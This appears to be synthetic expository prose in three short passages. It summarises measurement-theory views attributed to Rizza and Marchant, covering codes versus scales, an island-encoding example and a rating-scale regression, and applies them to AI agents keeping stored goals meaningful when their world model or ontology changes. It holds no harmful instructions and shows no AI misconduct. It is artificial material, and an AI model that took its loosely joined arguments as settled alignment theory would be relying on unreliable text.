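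Rizza defends the theory against the charge that it imposes rules on scientists, arguing that it only shows them what follows from their modelling choices. He treats measurement as a way of encoding information, and says a code doesn't have to preserve structure. Suppose a sender reports the positions of three islands by dividing a map into 35 squares and sending 35 binary digits, with a 1 for each square that contains an island. The receiver factors 35 into 5 and 7, draws a grid with 5 rows and 7 columns, and marks the islands. The string isn't a scale, but the receiver can still decode it. A code seems to describe many stored goals better than a scale does, because it requires only that the next model can recover the meaning of the goal the previous model stored.

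Marchant is the most relaxed about breaking the rules, accepting statements that depend on a scale as long as they name the scale. Marchant even accepts a straight line relating people's ratings of Greek food, on a five-point scale, to the distance between Greece and their birthplace. The true relationship is almost certainly not linear, but the approximation may be good enough for a restaurant chain owner choosing locations.

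By this standard, a goal tied to one network's coordinates is acceptable if the agent also stores a description of those coordinates. Such a description helps less when the agent's ontology changes. Everyone in Marchant's audience can read the five-point scale, but an agent may have a perfect description of the old scale and nothing in its new model to apply it to.
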